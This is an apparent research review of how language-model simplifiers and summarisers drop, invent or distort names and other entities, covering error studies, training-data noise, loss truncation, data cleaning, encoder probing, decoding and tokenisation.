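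### Health texts and a commercial product

Later studies mostly find that newer models make fewer errors, but they don't agree on a rate. *Simplify-This* (Cohen, Bul and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 error analysis by Wu and Arase in which GPT-4 produced fewer erroneous simplifications than earlier fine-tuned models. *Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track* (2025), which covers a shared task on rewriting medical abstracts for the public, reports that the most fluent systems generally also received high ratings for factual accuracy. However, large and convincing hallucinations still occurred, even when a system was rewriting a single line.

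The paper also describes how older rule-based systems mostly got the grammar wrong and the facts right, whereas neural systems more often write fluent sentences with wrong facts. A reader who has come to trust a mostly accurate system has less reason to look for such errors.

*Evaluation of Machine Translation Errors in German Plain Language Texts* (Ahrens, Deilen and colleagues, 2025) reports a more detailed test, comparing ChatGPT running GPT-4o with SUMM AI, a commercial tool that rewrites German in easier forms. The tested version of SUMM AI had extra training on articles from the German health magazine that supplied the 30 source texts. Trained linguists marked the errors, counting those in information generally, not just names.

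ChatGPT's texts had 44.7 accuracy errors per 1,000 tokens, compared with 9.4 for SUMM AI. Accuracy errors cover mistranslations, missing content, hallucinations, and wrong or absent explanations. ChatGPT's texts had 33.5 hallucinations per 10,000 words, compared with 11.7 for SUMM AI.

The gap shrinks when the errors are counted per text. SUMM AI's versions averaged 1,225 words and ChatGPT's 418, so an average text from either system contained about 1.4 hallucinations. ChatGPT still made more accuracy errors overall, with an average of roughly 19 per text compared with 12 for SUMM AI. Different teams of annotators marked the two systems' texts, which could account for some of the difference, and the study didn't grade how serious each error was.

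In one of the errors, the source lists acetylsalicylic acid, ibuprofen, diclofenac and paracetamol, and the output lists "Aspirin, ibuprofen and paracetamol". Replacing "acetylsalicylic acid" with the familiar name "Aspirin" helps the reader. But the output omits diclofenac, so a patient who takes it would not learn that the passage applies to them.

Carrer, Säuberli and colleagues (2026) report more favourable results for GPT-4o in *Evaluating LLM-based Text Simplification for German*. They tested it alongside another product, capito.ai, and found that correcting a machine's draft was around 30% more productive than simplifying the text by hand. GPT-4o's simplifications also improved readers' comprehension. However, a draft can save an editor time and still contain a wrong name that the editor has to fix.

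*LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025), from Google, reports the largest reader study. In it, 4,563 people answered questions about 31 texts on subjects such as medicine, law and finance. Participants read the original, a simplification by Gemini 1.5 Flash, or both, assigned at random. When participants could look back at the text, those with only the simplification answered 48.2% of questions correctly, compared with 44.3% for those with only the original. The gain was largest for medical articles, at 14.6 percentage points.

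Guidroz and colleagues built an automatic check for fidelity. A second Gemini model split the original into separate claims, looked for each one in the rewritten text, and gave penalty points for errors, with four for a false addition and two for a missing claim. They used this check to improve the simplifier's prompt over 824 rounds, but they don't report how often the final system made each error. Readers did worse on some questions after simplification, and the researchers couldn't tell whether this was due to chance or distorted information.

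They print the passages behind the three largest gains. These keep the names of the drug semaglutide, the lung disease and the liver cells, usually with an explanation. But one changes a disease that is "increasingly recognized" into one "that's becoming more common", which is a different claim. Readers can therefore learn more from a simplified text even when it contains an error the questions don't test.

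### Studies that count names

Lamelas counted invented names directly but did not count lost ones. In preliminary tests at a temperature of 0.7, the share of outputs with at least one unmatched entity was 83% for a fine-tuned GPT-2 and 95% for a fine-tuned GPT-Neo with 125 million parameters. Both are among the smallest and oldest language models still used in research. Because of these high rates, Lamelas switched to greedy decoding for the final tests. The small models still did worse on this measure than GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, but the final rates appear only in a chart.

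*Automatic Simplification of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures Descriptions* comes closest to counting lost names, using 40 reports of software security flaws. Its recogniser detects security terms, so most of what it counts is not people or places.

| Text | Average entities | Average words |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.60 | 44 |
| GPT-4o, revised after experts' comments | 2.23 | 60 |
| GPT-4o | 1.65 | 55 |
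| Gemma 3 4B | 1.33 | 35 |
| Gemma 3 4B with a glossary | 2.85 | 55 |

GPT-4o's simplifications had 37% fewer entities than the originals, even though they were 26% longer. Some of this loss may be good simplification, since a plain explanation can replace a technical term. But the versions revised after security experts commented had only 14% fewer entities than the originals, which suggests that GPT-4o had removed some terms that mattered. The experts approved only five of its 40 first versions without changes. The entity figures are averages of totals, so replacing one entity with another would not change them.

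*Text-Preserving Lossy Text Compression* (2026) matched the names themselves, but on a different task, in which characters are deleted from news articles or other texts and a language model rebuilds the original. In a sample of 200 articles, one method removed half of the text and left 13.5% of the named entities intact, but 76% were present after reconstruction. The method had mostly removed spaces and vowels inside words, which left enough letters for the model to guess from. Entities with no match in the original were usually distorted versions of real ones, not pure inventions. A simplifier receives its source undamaged, so its error rates should be much lower, but this result is a reason to compare unmatched names with similar names in the source before calling them inventions.

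None of these studies measures both lost and invented names in simplifications by a model from late 2026, and there may be no published count of this kind. Research on simplification tends to use older models than people do. *Writerslogic at the CLEF 2026 SimpleText Track* used GPT-4o-mini, Carrer and colleagues used GPT-4o, and Cohen and colleagues tested models with fewer than a billion parameters. Another 2026 study, *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries*, concludes that language models can make a text easier to read but somewhat less technically accurate. It doesn't count lost or invented names.

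The older percentages are therefore a poor guide to a current model, which probably makes fewer of these errors. A developer who needs a rate has to measure it on their own texts, using a large sample if the errors are rare. If reviewers check 300 randomly chosen outputs and find no invented names, the true rate could still be about 1%.

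## Errors learned from training data, and what cleaning the data changes

Many of the references used to train rewriting systems contain names that their sources lack, so a model trained on them can learn to invent names. Other source-reference pairs can teach it to leave names out. Several teams have tested these explanations by cleaning the training data and measuring how the output changes.

### How training rewards an unsupported name

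The training penalty for a reference word w\*, −log P(w\*), is the same whether or not the source supports that word. Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, give an example from Gigaword, a dataset for writing news headlines. The source sentence reports that Microsoft is unveiling a new system for personal computers, and the reference headline adds that businesses can get it on Thursday. The source doesn't mention Thursday, but the model is penalized heavily unless it gives that word some probability.

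A short calculation shows how much probability training encourages. Suppose the model can't tell certain sources apart, and a share q of their references have "Thursday" at this point. If the model gives "Thursday" a probability of p, the average penalty for this choice is

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

The average penalty is lowest when p equals q. If q is 0.1, the penalty is 0.33 when p is 0.1 but 0.69 when p is 0.001. A model that almost never invented the day would therefore score worse in training than one that gave it a 10% chance.

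With random sampling, the model would then write "Thursday" in about a tenth of these headlines. Greedy decoding would leave it out as long as some other word was more probable, but this doesn't help when the preceding words require a name or date. Many Cochrane plain-language summaries include the phrase "The evidence is current to", followed by a date that the technical abstract doesn't give. Once a model has written that phrase, a date has to follow, even if each possible date is improbable.

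Flores and Cohan show several systems' simplifications of the same Cochrane abstract. A fine-tuned BART dated the evidence to February 2019, and a second system to September 2016. A third gave both May 2017 and March 2017 in the same text.

Omissions can arise in the same way. If the references often skip a name, training raises the probability of words that continue without it.

### Where the faulty pairs come from

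Software paired the sentences in WikiLarge, so many of the pairs are faulty. Ma, Seneviratne and Daskalaki (2022), in *Improving Text Simplification with Factuality Error Detection*, reproduce a pair about a man who travelled to Brittany in 1928 to study stone crosses. The "simple" sentence moves the trip to 1929 and adds that he published a work called *Cousas*. Ma and colleagues flagged 31% of WikiLarge's pairs because the simple sentence had an entity with no close match in the source. Some of these were probably flagged because the entity recogniser made a mistake or the simple sentence added a useful explanation. The paper also cites an earlier manual check of 200 pairs from another Wikipedia corpus, which found that 17% were misaligned.

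Matching whole articles creates a different problem, since an English Wikipedia page often changes after someone has simplified it. In *SWiPE*, Laban, Vig and colleagues (2023) applied an automatic alignment check to Sun and colleagues' Wikipedia dataset, and only 37% of its training pairs passed. For their own dataset, they searched the history of each English page for the version that best matched the simple one. Annotators, most of them Simple Wikipedia editors, still found extraneous information in 36.5% of about 5,000 pairs.

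When Newsela's editors moved a name to a neighbouring sentence, a dataset of separate sentence pairs contains one pair in which the simplified sentence drops the name and another in which it adds a name missing from the original. Devaraj and colleagues point out that this causes problems for systems trained on single sentences.

XSum's faults come from using an article's first sentence as the summary and the rest as the source. In one example from Flores and Cohan, the reference summary reports that fire destroyed two tourist buses in Belfast, while the source names a hotel and its street but not the city. Nan and colleagues found that only 79% of the names in XSum's training references had a match in the source, compared with 96.5% for CNN/DailyMail.

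### Filtering the references

If unsupported names in the references cause invented names in the output, removing them should reduce the number of invented names. Nan and colleagues filtered the training references in the same way as the test references, deleting every sentence with an unmatched name. This removed a third of the XSum pairs, leaving 135,155 of 203,540. They fine-tuned BART on the original and filtered versions of three news summarisation datasets and averaged five runs for each.

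| Dataset | Entity precision of original references | Model trained on original data | Model trained on filtered data |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | 79.0% | 93.6% | 98.2% |
| Newsroom | 90.6% | 97.0% | 98.0% |
| CNN/DailyMail | 96.5% | 99.4% | 99.9% |

On XSum, the share of output names without a match fell from 6.4% to 1.8%. The gain in percentage points was largest where the references were worst, as one would expect if the references were a cause of the errors. Nan and colleagues didn't train a model on data with a random third removed, but a smaller dataset alone is unlikely to raise precision this much.

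The absolute figures are probably too favourable for ordinary articles. The filtered test set kept only 7,574 of the 11,299 XSum articles, leaving out those whose opening sentences contained names missing from the rest of the text. A model may be especially likely to guess when summarising such articles.

Filtering had little effect on the scores against the references. Entity recall fell from 80.3% to 79.6%, and ROUGE-L from 37.2 to 36.9 out of 100. However, the printed examples suggest a loss that these scores can miss. Before filtering, BART's output compared coffee drinkers in Italy and the Netherlands with those in the UK, which the article never mentioned. After filtering, the output described people with a particular gene and left out all three countries, including the two that were in the article. The reference named no country either, so recall against it didn't fall. Anyone who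 filters simplification data should therefore also measure recall against the source.

### Loss truncation

Filtering requires software that can find and match names. Kang and Hashimoto's alternative, loss truncation, uses the model's own penalties to guess which references are faulty. They checked 300 Gigaword headlines by hand and found that 35% contained facts the source sentence didn't support. The total penalty, or loss, averaged 34.3 for these headlines and 20.5 for the others. Their method has three steps:

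1. Train on all the data at first, because early losses reveal little about the references.
2. Record recent losses and find the cutoff that separates the highest ones, such as the top 20%.
3. Continue training but skip every example above the cutoff, and update the cutoff regularly.

Kang and Hashimoto set truncation to skip 60% of the Gigaword examples. If 35% of the headlines were faulty, at least two-fifths of the skipped ones must have been sound. Crowd workers rated how well the articles supported the resulting headlines. The average was 3.79, compared with 3.63 for human headlines and 3.51 for an ordinary model with beam search, which keeps several partial outputs and favours the most probable. But Kang and Hashimoto had also selected their headlines from the most probable tenth of a larger set, so truncation may account for only part of the improvement.

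Flores and Cohan tested the method on three simplification datasets and two summarisation datasets. They suspected that the loss computed over a whole reference was a poor indicator of whether it contained an unsupported entity, so they compared average losses after one pass through the training data. Their entities include dates, numbers and some medical terms.

| Dataset | References with / without an unsupported entity | Unsupported / supported entity tokens |
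|---|---|---|
| Cochrane | 0.651 / 0.437 | 1.592 / 0.331 |
| MedEasi | 0.080 / 0.032 | 2.070 / 0.443 |
| ASSET | 0.055 / 0.034 | 3.392 / 0.300 |
| CNN/DailyMail | 0.134 / 0.112 | 1.842 / 1.447 |
| XSum | 0.049 / 0.043 | 0.946 / 1.354 |

References with unsupported entities had higher losses on average, but the two groups overlapped too much for a cutoff to separate them. Ordinary words greatly outnumber names, so they make up most of a reference's total loss. Suppose one reference has 20 ordinary words with a loss of 0.5 each and an unsupported name with a loss of 3, for a total of 13. Another has 30 such words and a supported name with a loss of 0.3, for a total of 15.3. A cutoff of 14 would skip the reference with the supported name and keep the one with the unsupported name.

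The entity-level version of loss truncation adds up the losses of entity tokens only:

entity score = sum of −log P(w\*) over the tokens in entities

It skips the example if this score is above the cutoff, and otherwise trains on the whole reference as usual. In the invented case, the scores are 3 and 0.3, so a cutoff of 1 would skip the right reference. (The printed formula has no minus sign. Taken literally, it would keep the examples with the highest entity losses, so this must be a slip.)

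Flores and Cohan also tried two kinds of filtering. One removed each reference sentence that contained an unsupported entity, and the other the whole pair. The table gives the hallucination rates in per cent, with the same measure for 100 human references from each test set in the second column.

| Dataset | Human references | Ordinary fine-tuning | Truncation by whole loss | Truncation by entity loss | Sentences removed | Pairs removed |
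|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane | 68 | 69.3 | 42.7 | 20.6 | 42.1 | 37.1 |
| MedEasi | 80 | 35.7 | 4.6 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 9.7 |
| ASSET | 14 | 17.0 | 14.2 | 6.9 | 12.8 | 22.3 |
| CNN/DailyMail | 74 | 68.1 | 58.8 | 61.3 | 32.0 | 66.7 |
| XSum | 83 | 76.9 | 72.6 | 75.5 | 70.0 | 69.3 |

The error rate after ordinary fine-tuning is close to the rate in the references on every dataset except MedEasi. This is consistent with models learning these errors from their training data, but text length could explain much of the pattern, since ASSET's texts are single sentences and Cochrane's are whole summaries.

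The entity-level version worked most clearly on Cochrane, where it cut the rate from 42.7% to 20.6%. But ROUGE fell from 37.6 to 21.8, and QuestEval from 0.515 to 0.431. The sample output has no invented date, but it refers to trials of "transabdominal amniotics", a garbled version of a treatment's name. The method may also discourage names in general, because the entity score is a sum. A reference with many supported names can exceed the cutoff, while one with no names always passes. Flores and Cohan don't report entity recall or output length, so some of the improvement may come from texts that contain fewer names.

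On ASSET the rate fell from 14.2% to 6.9%. The SARI and ROUGE scores printed beside the lower figure are identical to those for MedEasi, probably because of a copying error, so we can't tell from them whether quality suffered. The two versions of truncation also used different cutoff settings on ASSET, CNN/DailyMail and XSum, so it is harder to tell how much of any difference came from scoring only the entities.

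Flores and Cohan suggest that the entity-level version works better on Cochrane and ASSET because people wrote those references and they contain less noise. Their own count hardly supports this for Cochrane, where the figure is 68%, close to CNN/DailyMail's 74%. The entity losses better explain the XSum result. Unsupported entities there had lower losses than supported ones, so a high entity loss wrongly singled out references with supported entities.

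The choice of starting model may be the reason. Flores and Cohan started with a BART model already fine-tuned on XSum, which had probably learned to predict the kinds of names that XSum's references add. Even before further training, unsupported entities in XSum had slightly lower losses than supported ones, which was not true of any other dataset. The earlier fine-tuning may also explain why filtering XSum helped so little in their study, whereas Nan and colleagues, who started from BART without it, saw a large improvement.

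The CNN/DailyMail results are harder to explain by faulty references alone. The software found no unsupported entities in either filtered dataset, yet one produced a rate of 32.0% and the other 66.7%. Removing sentences makes the references shorter, so the first model probably learned to write shorter summaries, which have fewer chances for error. Each result also comes from a single training run. On Cochrane, removing whole pairs left only 245 of 3,568 examples, so that model's training data was much smaller as well as cleaner.

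### Cleaning Wikipedia data for simplification

Ma and colleagues kept the suspicious WikiLarge pairs but reduced their influence. They compared entities using embeddings and flagged a pair if any entity in the simple sentence had no source entity with a similarity above 0.6. They also flagged pairs whose simple sentence scored as harder to read than the source. During training, they multiplied the loss of a flagged pair by a weight between 0 and 0.5. Pairs with both faults received the product of two weights.

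The best overall setting used a weight of 0.02. On TurkCorpus, SARI rose from 42.46 to 43.25, and the estimated US school grade needed to read the output fell from 6.28 to 5.95. On ASSET the grade also fell, but SARI didn't change significantly. Suspicious pairs can therefore make a simplifier worse by the usual scores. Ma and colleagues didn't measure faithfulness or names and had no human evaluation, so it's unclear whether the new model invented fewer names.

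Ma and colleagues' rule, with its threshold of 0.6, may accept Antwerp as a match for Rotterdam. It also never flags a pair for losing an important name, because they assume that simplification may remove entities but not add them.

Laban and colleagues measured unsupported content more directly. They trained a classifier to recognise 19 kinds of edit, then used it to find and reverse additions and other unwanted edits throughout their dataset. BART added less extraneous information when trained on the cleaned data than on the original, though it still wrote some explanations. The result covers all added information, not just names, and they call it preliminary. They used the same classifier to clean the data and evaluate the outputs, so any additions it tends to miss could have stayed in the data and gone uncounted in the outputs.

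### References that omit information

Most cleaning experiments test only for additions, but Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser (2019), in *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation*, also tested for omissions. Their systems wrote restaurant descriptions from lists of facts, such as name, price range and a nearby landmark. Crowd workers had written the reference descriptions and often left facts out. One input described a coffee shop called Cotto, by the riverside near The Portland Arms, but one of its reference descriptions didn't mention the riverside.

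Dušek and colleagues corrected the inputs rather than the descriptions. A script deleted input facts that the description omitted, and added or changed facts to match the description. They trained a recurrent encoder-decoder model, TGen, on four versions of the data. The results below are percentages of the input facts in the original test set, without the component that TGen normally uses to choose among candidate outputs.

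| Training data | Missed | Added | Wrong value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.77 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Corrected for added facts only | 13.08 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Corrected for missing facts only | 2.26 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Corrected for both | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.21 |

Correcting omissions in the training data removed most omissions from the output, but correcting only the additions did little. Dušek and colleagues confirmed the pattern by checking 100 descriptions from the full version of TGen by hand. They found 22 missed facts with the original data and one after correcting only for missing facts. Cleaning also increased the number of distinct inputs from 4,862 to 8,362, so greater variety may also have helped.

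Cleaning the data hardly helped a second recurrent model, SC-LSTM, which missed 18.90% of facts with the original data and 17.39% with the cleaned data. Faulty references can therefore make a model omit information, but another model may omit nearly as much without them.

The same correction would be risky for simplification. A restaurant description was supposed to include every fact, but an editor simplifying a text may have a good reason to cut a name. If a developer deleted from the source every name that editors had cut, the model would never see an acceptable cut and would learn to keep everything. A safer approach is to correct only the pairs whose references omit names that the intended readers need.

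### Deletion and substitution in simplifiers

Devaraj and colleagues argue that simplifiers probably learn deletion from their training data, while substitution is more likely a bias of the models themselves. They base this on the error rates in the references and outputs they graded.

T5's deletions fit the claim well. Serious ones were much more common on Newsela than on WikiLarge, as they were in the references. But the data don't explain why serious deletions were so much more common in Dress's WikiLarge output than in the WikiLarge references.

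The evidence on substitution is also mixed. Most systems made more substitutions than the references, which suggests that the models introduced some of them. On WikiLarge, however, T5 made fewer substitutions (1.6% of outputs) than the references (7.6%). T5 changed so little of its input that it had few chances to replace anything.

T5 made more substitutions on Newsela (5.9%) than on WikiLarge, but Devaraj and colleagues also used different decoding methods for the two datasets. They used beam search for WikiLarge and random sampling from the more probable tokens for Newsela. Sampling can select a wrong word that beam search would reject, so the difference in substitutions may not come from the training pairs at all.

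A stronger test of whether substitutions come from the model or the training data would hold one of them constant, as Dušek and colleagues did for restaurant descriptions. Trained on the same original data, SC-LSTM gave a wrong value for 9.79% of facts and TGen for 0.11%. Cleaning the data reduced SC-LSTM's figure only to 8.12%, which suggests that some substitutions come from the model, at least in this older design. The question remains open for simplification, because the cleaning experiments by Ma, Laban, and Flores and Cohan didn't measure substitutions separately.

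The choice of model also affects how often invented names appear. Flores and Cohan trained two models on the same CNN/DailyMail references with ordinary loss truncation. Of the summaries from Flan-T5, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, 25.7% had an unsupported entity, compared with 58.8% for BART. Filtering by names also can't remove a reference that uses supported names in a false statement.

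### Evidence from large language models

Later studies have tested faulty references with large language models, mostly on hospital records. In *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024) studied rewriting doctors' notes as short summaries for patients, which combines summarisation and simplification. Two medical annotators checked 100 summaries written by doctors and found 286 details that were unsupported or contradicted by the notes, including 18 names and 29 locations. Many of these details were probably correct, since the doctors had information from outside the section of the record used as the source.

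Hegselmann and colleagues removed or replaced unsupported details in 100 summaries by hand, then fine-tuned Meta's open-weight 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on either the original or the cleaned versions. On 20 new notes, cleaning reduced hallucinations of all kinds from 2.60 to 1.55 per summary, while the number of missing key facts barely changed, from 3.77 to 3.73. Across all 20 summaries, unsupported names fell from three to one and unsupported locations rose from four to five. The sample is too small to show an effect on names.

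This version of Llama 2 had not been instruction-tuned, or trained further to follow requests. GPT-4 had, and Hegselmann and colleagues put five example summaries in its prompt instead of fine-tuning it. GPT-4 made 0.70 hallucinations per summary with the original examples (14 in total), 0.40 with cleaned examples (eight in total) and 0.45 with no examples. The researchers call the difference between original and cleaned examples marginal. None of the errors made with either set of examples involved more than one name.

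A newer experiment is consistent with faulty references causing harm but can't prove it. In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, on clinician-written summaries for the same kind of task. Hallucinations rose from 29 to 57, and unsupported names from one to three. They didn't repeat the fine-tuning with cleaned summaries, so the increase could come from unsupported details in those summaries, from the fine-tuning itself, or from both.

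Fine-tuning can also make a model less accurate on facts it already knows. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, trained language models to answer factual questions without a source text. When half of the training questions concerned facts the models didn't know, their accuracy on other facts they had known fell by about 15 percentage points. When every training question concerned a known fact, accuracy stayed stable.

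Kaplan and colleagues found that teaching a model that an invented city called Bergadena was in Greece caused errors about real cities such as Milan, but using random identifiers instead of city-like names caused almost none. An unsupported name in a reference might cause similar errors if it teaches the model a new fact. This would matter most when a simplifier adds an explanation from memory. The study didn't test whether models copied names correctly from a source, so it doesn't explain why a simplifier replaces a name that appears in the source.

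None of these experiments isolates the effect of faulty references on how an instruction-tuned simplifier handles names. To test this directly, researchers could fine-tune three copies of the same model, one on the original pairs, one on the cleaned pairs, and one on a random sample of the original pairs equal in size to the cleaned set, then count the lost and invented names in each copy's output.

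Developers who only prompt a model have no fine-tuning pairs to clean. When Hegselmann and colleagues prompted GPT-4 without examples, it still made nine errors in 20 summaries, though none involved a name. If faulty references contributed to those errors, they were in OpenAI's training data, which outside developers can't inspect or clean.

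## How names are lost or replaced inside the model

Noisy references can teach a model to drop or invent names, but they don't explain how a trained model loses or replaces a name in a particular sentence. The encoder may represent the name too weakly for the decoder to use, or the decoding rule may pick a wrong token. A rare name may be hard for the model to spell. What the model learned about the world may outweigh the source, or the parts of the network that copy names may fail. Researchers have studied each of these explanations, but almost never in simplification.

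### Weak encoding

Faille and colleagues investigated whether BART's encoder causes the model to omit entities, including dates and numbers, when it writes text from structured data. They gave BART sets of facts from WebNLG and from KELM, a collection based on the public database Wikidata. They often listed the same facts in several orders, because the order could change the output. Three annotators checked 12,886 of the resulting 71,644 texts, mostly ones in which software had already found an omission.

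The researchers then used two probes, which are tests of what information a network's internal numbers contain. The first needs no training:

1. Encode the input and average the result into a single list of numbers.
2. Replace an entity that the output omitted with the marker for an unknown word, then encode the input again.
3. Do the same for each entity that the output mentioned.
4. Compare how similar each new encoding is to the original.

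If the encoder represents an omitted entity weakly, replacing that entity should change the encoding little. In the example about Nurhan Atasoy, BART omitted Turkey but mentioned Istanbul, so replacing Turkey should change the encoding less than replacing Istanbul. This pattern held for 68% of the inputs with human-labelled omissions, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

For WebNLG test inputs whose entities and subject categories were new to the model, the figure was only 52%, not significantly different from chance. Faille and colleagues suggest that the encoder represents unfamiliar inputs less distinctly. But BART had not been trained on KELM either, and the figure for KELM was the highest, at 77%. For distortions the overall figure was 44%, so there was no general sign in this probe's results that BART encodes garbled names weakly.

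Repeated entities may also affect the comparison. Istanbul appears in two of the facts about Atasoy and Turkey in only one, so replacing Istanbul throughout alters more of the input. This could change the encoding more even if the encoder represented both places equally well.

The second probe is a small neural network that takes the averaged encoding and an entity, and predicts whether the output will mention that entity correctly. The table gives its F1 for finding errors and its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on correct entities and its accuracy on errors. Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

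| Test | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Distortions | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Control: random training labels | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Control: omissions, with random encoder weights | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| Upper bound: entities absent from the input | 0.97 | 0.98 |

The control with random labels is weak evidence, because no classifier could learn anything useful from them. The random encoder is a better control because it still gives different names different encodings. The probe's failure there suggests that it normally relies on something BART has learned. The probe also did well on entities that BART mentioned in some texts and omitted in others (F1 0.81), so it had not just learned a list of names that BART tends to omit. On the unfamiliar WebNLG inputs, where the first probe failed, this probe's F1 for omissions was still 0.69.

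Omissions and distortions seem to leave different traces in the encoding. A probe trained on omissions was no better than chance at finding distortions, and vice versa.

Results for T5 were stronger, at 89% for the first probe and an F1 of 0.80 for the second, but they depend entirely on labels from the automatic omission detector. The detector's F1 against human labels was only 0.58 on BART's texts, and a probe trained on such labels may partly learn to predict the detector's mistakes.

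None of this proves that weak encoding causes omissions. With greedy decoding, the encoder's output determines the decoder's text. A powerful enough probe could therefore predict every omission from the encoding, even if the encoding were perfect and the decoder caused the omissions. The encoding may also reflect the number of facts in the input, and that number could make omissions more likely for other reasons.

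Faille and colleagues acknowledge that probing finds only correlations, and they suggest changing the encodings directly. A researcher could strengthen only the part that represents Turkey. If BART then mentioned Turkey, and a similar change elsewhere had no such effect, weak encoding would be a much more convincing explanation for the omission. In a large language model without an encoder, the test would have to change the internal representations of the source tokens.

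### The decoding rule

A decoding rule can pick a wrong name even when the right one has the highest probability, as when random sampling puts Clara Whitcombe in Antwerp. To see how much the rule matters, Faille and colleagues generated texts from 500 WebNLG inputs using greedy decoding, beam search and two kinds of random sampling, then labelled all 2,000 texts by hand. One kind of sampling draws from the 50 most probable tokens, and the other from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9.

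For each pair of decoding rules, Faille and colleagues divided the number of entities that both texts omitted by the number that at least one omitted. If one text omits Turkey and Istanbul and the other omits only Turkey, the overlap is 1/2. The average overlap was between 0.53 and 0.63 for omissions and between 0.69 and 0.81 for distortions. They conclude that the decoding rule is probably not the main cause of these errors.

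That conclusion is reasonable, but with an overlap of about 0.6, many omissions still depend on the decoding rule. The study also doesn't state how it scored pairs in which neither text omitted anything, and counting them as full agreement would raise the average. In an automatic count over 1,779 inputs, greedy decoding produced 844 texts with an omission, and the other rules produced 974 to 985 each.

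Omissions that occur under all four rules could come from the decoder rather than the encoder, because the same decoder network computed the probabilities for every rule.

### Rare names and names in pieces

Unlike the early systems that failed on Buhari's name, current models can spell any name from word fragments called subword tokens. A program called a tokeniser divides text into these tokens. *Say Anything but This*, a 2026 study of tokenisation, gives the example of "Dormer", which a tokeniser splits into "Dorm" and "er". A model may later write the same word as "D", "orm" and "er". The reader sees no difference, but the model has not repeated the source's tokens.

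Tokenisers vary a lot in which names they store as a single token. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (2026) compares 12 tokenisers and finds 23,095 names that at least one stores whole, but only 4,052 that all 12 do. Among 7,469 of the more common names, 49.8% of those associated with men are a single token in at least one tokeniser, compared with 25.7% of those associated with women. These figures describe vocabularies and don't show that models make more mistakes with women's names.

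A name split into several tokens gives a model more chances to go wrong. If each token has a 99% chance of being right, a name with four tokens has a 96% chance. Some of the distorted names in Faille and colleagues' data begin correctly and then go wrong, as when BART turned "Lionsgate" into "Lionsburg" and "Columbia Records" into "The Columbus Records". These examples fit the explanation, but the study didn't compare names with different numbers of tokens.

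Faille and colleagues tested whether 12 simple features, including a name's length in characters and its frequency in the training data, could predict errors. The features predicted omissions poorly (F1 0.37) and distortions somewhat better (F1 0.59). The most useful features for predicting distortions were the entity's position, role and number of occurrences in the input, and the number of facts, rather than the name's length or frequency.

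Evidence that a name's frequency matters comes mostly from translation. *DEEP* (2021) tests giving a translation model extra training on entities before fine-tuning. In translation into Russian, this helped most with entities that were less frequent in the fine-tuning data. *Design Challenges in Named Entity Transliteration* (2018) reports that infrequent names were the hardest to convert from one script to another, but those names were also longer on average, and many may have had no settled spelling. Rarity probably matters less for an English simplifier, which can usually copy a name unchanged.

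A model may also replace a rare name with a better-known one when the source gives only part of the name. *Improving the Faithfulness of Abstractive Summarization via Entity Coverage Control* (Zhang, Yavuz and colleagues, 2022) describes an article about a football captain identified only as "Anderson". BART's summary named him Gary Anderson, but he was Steven Anderson. When the researchers put a blank before the surname and gave BART the whole article, its top two suggestions were "Craig" and "Gary", and "Steven" was fourth.

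Zhang and colleagues think that Steven Anderson's name appeared less often in BART's training data, but they didn't count how often either name occurred. Rarity also can't explain another of their examples, because YouTube is a common name. The article in that example reports that YouTube will stream a science competition, and the summary names the site as Gumtree.

### Knowledge that outweighs the source

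A model may write what usually goes with a name instead of what is in the source. Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?*, tested this in news-style summaries of Wikipedia biographies. They replaced each person's name with one from another country and left the rest of the text, including the stated nationality, unchanged. For example, when they renamed the French sprinter Antoine Richard "Naoki Tsukahara", BART wrote that he "was born in Tokyo, Japan to a Japanese father and French mother".

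The table gives the percentage of summaries that stated the nationality suggested by the new name instead of the one in the source. PEGASUS, another pretrained summariser, copied longer passages than BART did.

| Origin of the new name | BART | PEGASUS |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | 27.1% | 4.6% |
| Europe | 13.1% | 1.4% |
| Africa | 3.7% | 1.6% |
| The Americas | 2.8% | 0.6% |

Only the name changed, so this is good evidence that the name caused the error. To see whether the association came from pretraining, Ladhak and colleagues prompted the models, before fine-tuning, to complete "[Name] is a citizen of" with a country. The more accurately a model guessed a country, the more errors its summaries tended to contain for names from that country, with a rank correlation of about 0.8 for both models. Fine-tuning BART on other news datasets instead of XSum made the errors rarer, but mostly the same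 countries were worst affected. This suggests that pretraining largely determined which false nationalities appeared, while the fine-tuning data affected how often they did.

Song, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Entity-level Factual Adaptiveness of Fine-tuning based Abstractive Summarization Models*, measured how prior knowledge affects the probability of writing the right name. They chose names that a pretrained model could partly guess without the article, then replaced each one throughout the article and its reference summary. Their measure is

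drop = P(original name | original article) − P(new name | changed article)

Both probabilities are for the first token of the name, given the reference summary up to that point. For PEGASUS on XSum, the average drop was 0.55 for new names the model scored as fairly plausible in that context and 0.63 for those it scored as implausible. On CNN/DailyMail, whose summaries copy more from the articles, the drops were 0.24 and 0.30.

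These effects are large, but Song and colleagues chose names that the model already expected, so the effects should be smaller for ordinary names. Replacing a name can also leave other clues to the original in the article. Such clues may help explain a contrast in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), which compares two earlier studies of question answering. In one, models kept their remembered answer 47% of the time after researchers swapped an entity in the passage. In the other, models followed the passage 96% of the time when it was fluently written to contradict their remembered answer.

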